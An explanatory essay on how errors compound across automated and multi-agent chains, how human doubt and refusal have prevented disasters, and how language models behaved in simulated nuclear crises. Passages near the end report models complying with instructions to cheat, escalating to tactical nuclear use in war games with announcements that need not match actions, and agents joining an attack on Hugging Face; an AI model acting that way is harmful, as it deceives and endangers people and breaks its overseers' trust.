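Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for the money. Many paid from their savings, and some went to prison. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that senior people at the Post Office knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, but that the Post Office maintained Horizon's data were always accurate. The report also said that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

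Thousands of branches used the same system and many people saw the same problem, so the Post Office should have been able to detect the fault quickly. But subpostmasters have testified that when they called for help, staff told them nobody else was having trouble. So each shortfall looked like one person's mistake or theft. English courts made this worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024, about 15 years after subpostmasters began to find one another and compare accounts.

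## How errors build up over chains of automated steps

The Horizon fault harmed people in thousands of post offices because every branch used the same system. Errors can also build up within a single task, when each step uses the result of the previous one.

Suppose an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all 100 steps of a task succeed is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Now add a checker that looks at each step and corrects a share $c$ of the errors. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ steps all end up right is

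$$P = \left[1-(1-p)(1-c)\right]^n$$

| | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Checker catches 30% of errors | 93% | 50% | 0.09% |
| Checker catches 90% of errors | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A checker that catches 90% of errors lets the chain run for ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. One that catches only 30%, perhaps because it tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the agent, lets it run for about 1.4 times as many.

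Checking only the finished work is less effective than checking every step. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of bad results from the 100-step task, and the company reruns the task until a result passes. The company will need 2.3 runs on average, and about 15% of the results it accepts will still be wrong. If the same reviewer had checked every step, that figure would be 10%. Rerunning the task is safe only if no rejected attempt has already sent a payment or deleted a file.

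Real tasks often leave more room for error than this. A programmer who makes a typing mistake can see the error message and fix it, and so can an agent. Researchers therefore need to measure how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### Longer tasks

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a skilled person would.

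Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord thought this pattern would arise if tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. That would mean agents were poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

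If an agent completes 16-hour tasks half the time, the formula predicts 80% success on tasks of about 5 hours and 99% on 14-minute tasks. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a weaker source, gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, compared with the formula's prediction of about 5 hours.

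That is well below 5 hours, but the 50% horizon is too uncertain for the gap to mean much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Ord's formula would predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours and 44 minutes if the true 50% horizon were 8.5 hours, and nearly 18 hours if it were 55 hours.

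Other models show a similar gap, which is better evidence against a constant failure rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

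$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents were mostly around 0.6. Compared with the constant-rate model, this means agents do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. METR uses an S-shaped curve that fits the data slightly better still. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the three curves give very different answers for reliable work:

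| Curve | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, fitted to the two Mythos figures | 3 hours 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, $k = 0.6$ | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds |

The 99% column matters most for high-stakes work, but nobody has measured those horizons well. METR says that measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A hospital or bank therefore can't use a published 50% horizon to work out how long it can safely leave an agent unsupervised.

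People's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. A constant failure rate would give about 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, but it halves the success rate each time the length doubles, which doesn't follow from a constant failure rate. People may be better at noticing and fixing earlier mistakes. Ord also points out that the data mix people of different abilities, and the most able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

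### Whether failure becomes less likely

Mixing tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of its tasks and 32 hours on the rest. It will complete 73% of all 2-hour tasks and 58% of all 4-hour tasks. If the same constant failure rate applied to every task, it would complete only 53% of the 4-hour tasks (73% squared), so the agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on, although its failure rate is constant within each task.

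Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves of the kinds Ord and METR use can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more evidence. If the failure rate were constant within each task, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row would be four times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. An analysis Zhao cites found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this implies that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

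But the same result could arise because the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. The evidence is also weaker in METR's newer set of tasks, where the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao thinks settling the question will take experiments that test the same task at several lengths.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the risk of failure at each step rises as a task goes on, and advises companies to expect a lower success rate than a constant risk would imply. But its own projections contradict this, because success falls from 42% at eight steps to 24% at a hundred, which means most of the failures come in the first eight steps.

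### Consistent failures and occasional ones

Repeated runs also help people decide how to supervise an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as separate from accuracy. Its measures include whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it repeats a task, and whether it takes similar steps each time, because varying steps make the agent harder to audit and change how it can fail.

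Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on eight of ten kinds of task and always fails on the other two, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every kind. A company can test the first agent, find the two kinds of task it can't do, and give them to people. Testing the second agent won't show which future runs will fail, but running each task three times and taking the majority answer raises its success rate to about 90%, if the runs are independent and the wrong answers agree. Repeating tasks doesn't help the first agent because it makes the same mistakes every time.

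When an AI agent repeats a task, it often gets the same result. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Zhao, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A company that relies on retries as a safeguard will therefore get less protection than the average success rate suggests.

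### Damage to documents

An agent can also seem to complete a task while damaging the material it works on. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave language models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and paired each editing instruction with one that reversed it. For example, a model had to split an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the merged file with the original.

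After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the documents' content on average. The average loss across all 19 models was half.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Score after 20 if every pair did as much damage as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

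The damage grew more slowly than simple multiplication would predict. This may be because the experiment reused the same editing tasks, so later edits could spoil parts that were already wrong. Early scores also predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

Each edit was made in a new session with only the current version of the document, so the model couldn't compare it with the original or recover what an earlier session had lost. Python code was the major exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss. The models couldn't run the code in the main experiment, so this success didn't come from error messages. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files and running code, the models scored about six points worse on average. The researchers describe their setup as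 basic, and a better setup or a newer model might do better.

The errors were few but severe. Keeping old versions of files widens the margin for error because a company can then undo such damage completely, but someone has to notice it first, and one wrong amount in a ledger is easy to miss. The experiment exposed errors by having a model undo its edits and comparing the result with the original. Nobody makes this comparison in ordinary work, where edits aren't meant to be reversed. A careful company could run the same check on important edits, although a mistake in the undoing would cause a false alarm.

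### Errors that pass between agents

Companies often divide long tasks among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, giving both the same computing budget. In one type of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results.

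The paper reports that teams whose agents worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, made from records of the agents' work, of how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused. They don't measure how many more tasks the teams failed. A single agent failed 53% of the tasks, teams whose agents worked separately failed 63%, and teams with a coordinator failed 54%.

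On average, an uncoordinated team did moderately worse than one agent, and adding a coordinator only made up the difference, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately before combining their findings. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, a team with a coordinator 28%, and an uncoordinated team 17%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object. The teams split this short sequence between agents and used up their budget on messages. With a larger budget, they might have fallen less far behind.

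*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. When the agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next. In the paper's model of how errors spread, an agent is more likely to accept a claim if several others repeat it, even if they all got it from the same place, as people do with rumours. A reviewer at the end of such a chain might see five agents agree and reasonably take that as confirmation, even though the claim came from only one source.

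### A million steps without an error

Some chains can succeed even when they are extremely long. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had asked leading language models for the whole sequence at once. The models did well with up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, but failed almost every time with more.

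Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate task. They asked a model for the next move again and again until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. They also threw away answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly as well. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

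$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of completing all the moves is practically zero. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance is about 34%, and with a lead of four it is about 99%. A lead of four requires at least four answers per move, or more than four million in all, but small, cheap models were good enough.

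The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers already knew how to divide it into steps, and each step needed only a little information about the current position, so the model didn't have to keep track of a long history. Each move also had one exact answer, so a computer could count identical votes. The voting finished before the system made each move, so a wrong answer did no harm if it was outvoted.

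Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model prefers a particular wrong move 60% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of choosing correctly from 40% to about 16%. One such step in a million would be enough to ruin the whole solution. Voting removes random mistakes but reinforces shared ones, so the correlation between models' errors matters here too.

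Much professional work lacks these features. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what has already failed. Nobody can list the steps beforehand. Votes on an edited contract are also hard to count, because two good versions will rarely be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes.

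Dividing the work is useful even without voting, as long as someone can check each part. An agent with a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 16 hours will do 32 hours' worth of work on average to complete a 16-hour task if the company checks only the end result and starts again after each failure. If the company can check perfectly after each hour's worth and repeat only the part that failed, the average is less than 17 hours' worth.

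### Chains of people

Human organisations lose information at handovers too. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors at nine children's hospitals fell by 23% after doctors adopted a standard way of handing over patients at the end of a shift. The researchers compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed, but the result suggests that ordinary handovers were causing a good deal of harm.

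People carrying out a chain of steps can question an instruction that looks odd. If each of ten people has an independent 20% chance of questioning it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If ten copies of one model all respond in the same way, the chance stays at 20%. The difference between real human and AI chains will be smaller than in this example, because people who work together don't respond independently either, and developers can tell agents to stop and ask when something looks wrong.

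Questioning an automated result helps only if someone follows up. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software gave thruster data in imperial units and another team's software read them as metric. The numbers looked normal, and the error lasted through months of flight. It showed only when people compared the data with the spacecraft's actual path. Some navigators noticed the mismatch and raised it informally, but nobody resolved it before the spacecraft reached Mars.

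## Whether human hesitation and refusal prevent disasters

The navigators who questioned the Mars Climate Orbiter's course couldn't save it, but people have sometimes prevented disasters by ignoring a plan, a computer or a superior. Machines that follow instructions more closely might remove this protection. People who make this argument often treat three separate claims as one: that people improvise when a plan fails, that they doubt signals that make no sense, and that they refuse or delay harmful orders. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a pilot who can land a crippled aircraft might still obey an unlawful order.

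### Improvising when a plan fails

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* that accident investigators' usual focus on what went wrong gives a misleading picture of the people involved. The usual approach, which they call Safety-I, defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, and it treats people mainly as a hazard because they are the most variable part of a system. Their alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as having as many things as possible go right. A task that fails once in 10,000 attempts succeeds 9,999 times, which they attribute largely to people adjusting their work to conditions the procedure doesn't cover. They recommend combining the two approaches.

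Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to airlines in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a study for NASA. They compare accident research to the Allies' plan in the Second World War to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that bombers hit elsewhere had not come back. Researchers who study only accidents also see an unrepresentative sample, because they miss every flight on which somebody prevented an accident.

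Pilots often deviate from the plan. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% kept fully to the published height and route for their arrival. This doesn't show that the deviations made anyone safer, because some pilots may have been avoiding storms and others may have had no good reason.

Better evidence comes from an analysis of 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast at 1,000 feet. The researchers used a program to find the conditions that tended to precede the excess speed, then examined flights that had met the same conditions but ended normally. In some of these, the pilot had acted early, for example by slowing the descent. This method identifies a specific problem and what someone did to avoid it, although flying too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than a crash.

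### The 157,000 estimate

The best-known number in this debate comes from a much rougher method. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, started with the world's jet flights from 2007 to 2016, which numbered about 244 million and included 388 accidents. He assumed that pilots had dealt with a malfunction on 20% of the normal flights and that human error had played a part in 80% of the accidents. Dividing one by the other gives

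$$\frac{0.20 \times 244{,}000{,}000}{0.80 \times 388} \approx \frac{48{,}800{,}000}{310} \approx 157{,}000$$

so pilots would have intervened about 157,000 times for each accident involving human error.

The 20% comes from a 2013 report published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Trained observers on ordinary flights had recorded a malfunction as a threat on one flight in five. According to the report, pilots regularly manage such malfunctions with checklists written for the purpose, and most malfunctions don't lead to accidents or even incidents. A pilot who handles a malfunction therefore hasn't necessarily prevented an accident.

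Suppose that a share $s$ of the malfunctions would have ended in an accident if no pilot had intervened. Pilots then prevented $157{,}000 \times s$ accidents for each accident involving human error. If $s$ is one in 1,000, that is 157 accidents prevented. If $s$ is one in a million, it is about 0.16, and human error contributed to about six times as many accidents as pilots prevented by handling malfunctions. Nobody has measured $s$, so the figure of 157,000 cannot show whether pilots make flying safer overall. It also cannot show whether a computer could have worked through the same checklists.

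The estimate leaves out other things that pilots do, which could make it too low. The same observers, who audited flights for airlines around the world, recorded bad weather on almost 60% of flights and found that only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had first entered in the computer.

Holbrook called the calculation a thought experiment, but others have repeated it with more confidence. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA team's article in the magazine of the American pilots' union ALPA, introduces it as a thought exercise and concludes that "pilots cause safety every day". ALPA campaigns against smaller cockpit crews. BALPA, a British pilots' union, presents the figure simply as a NASA study's estimate.

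Emergencies without a checklist are stronger evidence for the value of human improvisation than routine malfunctions are. In January 2009 a US Airways jet hit a flock of birds shortly after leaving New York and lost thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Investigators concluded that choosing the river over an airport had given them the best chance of survival, and that the aircraft's automatic stall protection had also helped.

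### What success can teach

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 overdoses, thinks Safety-II is based on a confusion. In *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), she objects that "things going right" is too vague to guide anyone. For example, a chemical plant meeting its production target counts as something going right, even if the plant poisons the neighbourhood on the same day. She also denies that engineers ever relied mainly on investigating accidents, and says most of their work has always gone into preventing them.

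Her more serious objection is that people learn the wrong lessons from success. If someone skips a step and nothing bad happens, they learn that the step is unnecessary, and they may discover the limit of safe behaviour only by crossing it. In one of her cases, a nurse had never given a certain drug before a type of surgery, and no patient had been harmed. A new operation required the drug, but nobody told the nurse, everyone assumed someone else was giving it, and the patient was harmed.

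To an observer, the nurse's habit would have looked much like the sensible adjustments that Hollnagel and colleagues admire. Still, Leveson says engineers keep people in systems that could run automatically because people are flexible. She wants designs that let people use that flexibility safely, and she doesn't conclude that machines should replace them.

This flexibility can also give engineers time to correct a machine. When they find an error in an aircraft's navigation data, a regulator can warn pilots, who work around it until a repair is ready. An aircraft without a pilot might have to stay on the ground or receive a hurried update.

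### Nuclear false alarms

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles, and radar had not confirmed this one. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

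It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts often say. He had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. But Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack that autumn and would have had only minutes to decide, so a confident report from Petrov could have been very dangerous. Petrov himself said that he had been far from sure the alarm was false, and that colleagues with purely military training would probably have reported an attack.

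An example with invented numbers shows why Petrov's reasoning was sound. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000, so false alarms outnumber real ones by 100 to one. Suppose also that half of all false alarms would show as few as five missiles, but only 1% of real attacks would. About one in 5,000 such alarms would then be real. A computer can do this arithmetic, but only if someone has thought beforehand about what a real attack would look like. Petrov could apply what he knew about nuclear strategy to an alarm that his instructions told him to report.

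Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, imagines an AI in Petrov's place. It follows fixed rules, has permission to retaliate based on the satellite data, and starts a nuclear war. The scenario illustrates a real danger, but Maggetti designed the AI without Petrov's doubt, so his assumptions determined the result. He also asked three chatbots what an AI would have done, and their answers broadly supported him, but a chatbot's opinion about a famous event is very weak evidence of how a warning system would behave.

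The story of Vasili Arkhipov is less certain than Petrov's. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The New Atlantis (2015) gives the popular version, in which Arkhipov was the only one of three officers to veto a launch. That version comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, who said decades later that the exhausted captain had ordered the torpedo made ready before Arkhipov and others calmed him down. Other veterans of the mission have disputed Orlov's account, and it isn't clear that the captain meant to fire. In a 1997 account, Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain could easily have believed he was under attack.

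American officers identified the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking satellites and radars directly, so the outcome did not depend on one person's courage. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air-defence command, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers took about six minutes to confirm that there was no attack. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip twice produced false missile warnings, and bomber crews started their engines. The former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that during one such alarm the president's national security adviser got a night-time call saying 2,200 missiles were on their way, and was about to wake the president when another call cancelled the warning. Accounts differ on which alarm this was.

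In these cases, the protection came from a second source of information and a few minutes to use it. Designers could give a machine both, or remove both by letting it act on a single source. A person whose only information came from the faulty computer would have been no better off than such a machine.

### When people fail to doubt

Less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people aboard. The pilot said years later that he had seen two rows of windows and had known it was a civilian type of aircraft, but had not told his controllers, who had not asked.

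On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had about seven minutes to decide what to do. They reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and sending a military identification signal, but the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing and sending a civilian signal. The investigators thought the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had interpreted the data to fit that expectation.

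On the Vincennes, the computer had the right data and the crew misread it, which is the opposite of the failure people fear in an automated warning system. The display design probably contributed, since Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude as a number and did not make it obvious whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain of a nearby American frigate had judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but he was not the one deciding whether to fire.

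People can also doubt a true warning. On the morning of December 7, 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. The officer who took the call thought they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to attack Pearl Harbor.

Kania (2018) warns in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that putting a person in the loop is not enough, because another officer in Petrov's place might have trusted the system. Automation bias would make that more likely as people grow used to relying on machines.

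Wald's point about the bombers also applies to these stories. They don't show how often people in the same position would have failed, just as accident statistics leave out the disasters that people prevent. If an officer had failed to prevent a nuclear war, few historians would have survived to describe it. Suppose there had been five false alarms in which only one person's doubt could prevent a nuclear war, and it did so every time. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a 45% chance of failure on each occasion.

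### Orders that need many people

A government that wants to repress its population needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and prison guards. Any of them can refuse, warn the victims or work slowly. The New Atlantis argues that an automated military that followed its doctrine exactly would remove a safeguard that has so far helped keep wars from escalating out of control. The same argument applies to governments that use force against their own citizens.

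In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to seize the Russian parliament building, but members of the elite Alpha unit would not storm it, and the coup collapsed within days. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other officers carried out the crackdown. A refusal is much more likely to stop an order if the person who refuses is hard to replace or many people refuse together.

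Refusal is also less common than these stories might suggest. In 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his men that those who did not feel up to shooting Jewish civilians could step out. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 did so at first. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to give another person what they thought were severe electric shocks. (Some may have suspected that the shocks were fake.)

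In another version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and only four of 40 people then obeyed to the end. Correlated errors usually narrow the margin for error, but here correlation helps, because one person's refusal makes the next more likely. Replacing half of a unit with obedient machines would therefore halve the number of people who might refuse and also remove colleagues whose example the others might have followed.

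### Inefficiency as protection

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues made a related argument about everyday policing in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015). Legislators write many laws on the assumption that the police will catch only some offenders and will let others off. If a machine detects every offence, identifies the offender and imposes the penalty, the same law becomes much harsher without anyone voting to change it. Hartzog and colleagues therefore want designers to preserve some inefficiency.

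Suppose a commuter drives slightly over the speed limit twice a day, 250 days a year, and the fine is 150 dollars. If the police catch one offence in 1,000, the driver gets a ticket about once every two years and pays 75 dollars a year on average. A camera that caught every offence would issue 500 tickets a year, totalling 75,000 dollars. Legislators who expected every offence to lead to a fine would surely have chosen a smaller fine or a higher limit.

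Inefficiency also limits the damage from a mistaken rule. Before Australia's automated Robodebt scheme, officials sometimes made the same mistake of averaging people's incomes, but they only had enough staff to investigate about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016, the scheme was sending out about 20,000 notices a week.

The strongest reply is that discretion also allows prejudice. In a 2021 paper, the economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. Officers often reduced the fine by writing down a lower speed than they had measured, but they did this less often for minority drivers than for white drivers. Goncalves and Mello estimated that about 42% of officers discriminated.

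Automation does not guarantee equal treatment, even with traffic cameras, which don't take the driver's race into account. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that households in Chicago's mostly Black and Hispanic ZIP codes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in mostly white ones. One likely reason was that more of the cameras in Black neighbourhoods stood beside wide roads that encourage speeding.

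A city could write some leniency into the rule, for example by ticketing no one who is only a few miles an hour over the limit. This would remove the officer's chance to discriminate and prevent most of the commuter's 500 tickets. It would not help a driver rushing an injured child to hospital unless the designers had thought of that case or the driver could appeal to a person. A written tolerance is also a less durable limit on enforcement than a fixed number of staff, because a government can lower the tolerance overnight but takes much longer to hire and train thousands of officers.

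### Language models in simulated crises

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI systems show the restraint that people sometimes do. In *Human vs. Machine*, 214 national security experts role-played teams advising the American president in a fictional crisis with China. The researchers then had language models simulate the same teams and compared the models' choices with the experts'.

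The models and the experts agreed on much of the overall response but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results depended on which model the researchers used and on whether the model made the team's choices directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. Those discussions were implausibly harmonious. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the teams did.

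This last result matters more for the margin for error than the average level of aggression does, because human restraint has often come from a minority. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* notes that almost all of President Kennedy's advisers in 1962 recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and negotiation. An AI that reproduced the advisers' majority view would have recommended an attack, as would a vote among them. If simulated advisers never seriously disagree, a leader who consults them won't hear an objection that might change the decision.

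The experiment is limited because its models are now old, nobody's life depended on the choices, and experts playing a game may be bolder or more cautious than they would be in office. It is better evidence of how those models differed from people than of what current models would do.

Kenneth Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

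At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. None of the models chose any of the eight options for giving way, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily when it faced a deadline. Testing it only without a deadline would have given a falsely reassuring result.

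No human teams played Payne's games, so the results don't show that people would have done better. The scenarios also put heavy pressure on both sides, and the models may have treated them as games to win. The political scientist Reid Pauly found in 2018 that American officials and experts who played Cold War crisis games were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but their scenarios and rules differed from Payne's. Ordinary people may be less reluctant. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60% of American respondents approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

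### Building machines that refuse

Developers can train AI systems to refuse harmful requests, but Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that language models were more likely than people to carry out dishonest instructions. In their experiments, people could earn more by having an agent misreport the result of a die roll. When told outright to cheat, human agents often refused, whereas the models usually complied. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat in that task reduced cheating more than general reminders about ethics did.

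A refusal that developers train into a model applies to every copy. At best, this would be more reliable than any refusal an army could train into its soldiers. But whoever controls the model can train the refusal out of every copy at once, and a government planning repression would have a strong reason to do so. Refusal by some machines may achieve little if the rest can do the work alone. The attack on Hugging Face went ahead even though about 500 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents did not join it, for whatever reason.

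Machines that refuse or override people create a different danger. Maggetti suggests giving more authority to people or machines depending on which is less likely to make the worse error. In nuclear warning, the worse error is to act on a false alarm, so people should have a veto, independent confirmation and a guaranteed minimum time to think. In a chemical plant or a reactor, he considers it worse to miss a real danger, so an automatic system might shut the plant down against the operators' wishes. Disabling that system would take two officials, and the regulator would hear of it immediately.

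His example for the second case is Chernobyl, where he imagines operators silencing an AI's correct warnings. The actual accident shows how hard such a system would be to get right. The emergency shutdown briefly strengthened the reaction, so an AI that triggered the shutdown only once the danger was obvious could have caused the explosion it was meant to prevent. The AI would have had to step in earlier, before the operators had withdrawn so many control rods, when the case for overruling them looked weaker.

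It can also be hard to know beforehand which error does more harm. Maggetti gives aircraft control as a case where missing a danger is worse. Automatic limits have prevented stalls when pilots kept giving the wrong commands, but the Boeing 737 MAX software behind two fatal crashes was also meant to prevent stalls.

A more modest design lets a machine delay an action or ask for confirmation, but not start an action on its own. The sailor who can abort a carrier landing but not approve one has this kind of authority. The design works well for a payment or an arrest warrant, which can usually wait an hour, and badly for a missile defence system that has seconds to respond. It also depends on a person giving the machine the right answer. The Waymo that asked about a school bus's signals in Austin drove on because a person answered incorrectly.

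In late 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to start a nuclear war. Brookings argues that such a ban should also cover conventional attacks on nuclear weapons, since those could start a nuclear war indirectly. It accepts that a well-designed AI might sometimes recommend more restraint than the people around it, and that leaders could use one to check their own thinking. Such an AI could advise against a launch without the power to order one.

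## Whether people can catch the mistakes of AI systems

Many plans for using AI safely leave the final decision to people. For example, an AI might be allowed to advise against a missile launch but not to order one. These plans work only if the people in charge notice when the AI is wrong, know what to do instead, and still have time to do it.

### What automation leaves for people

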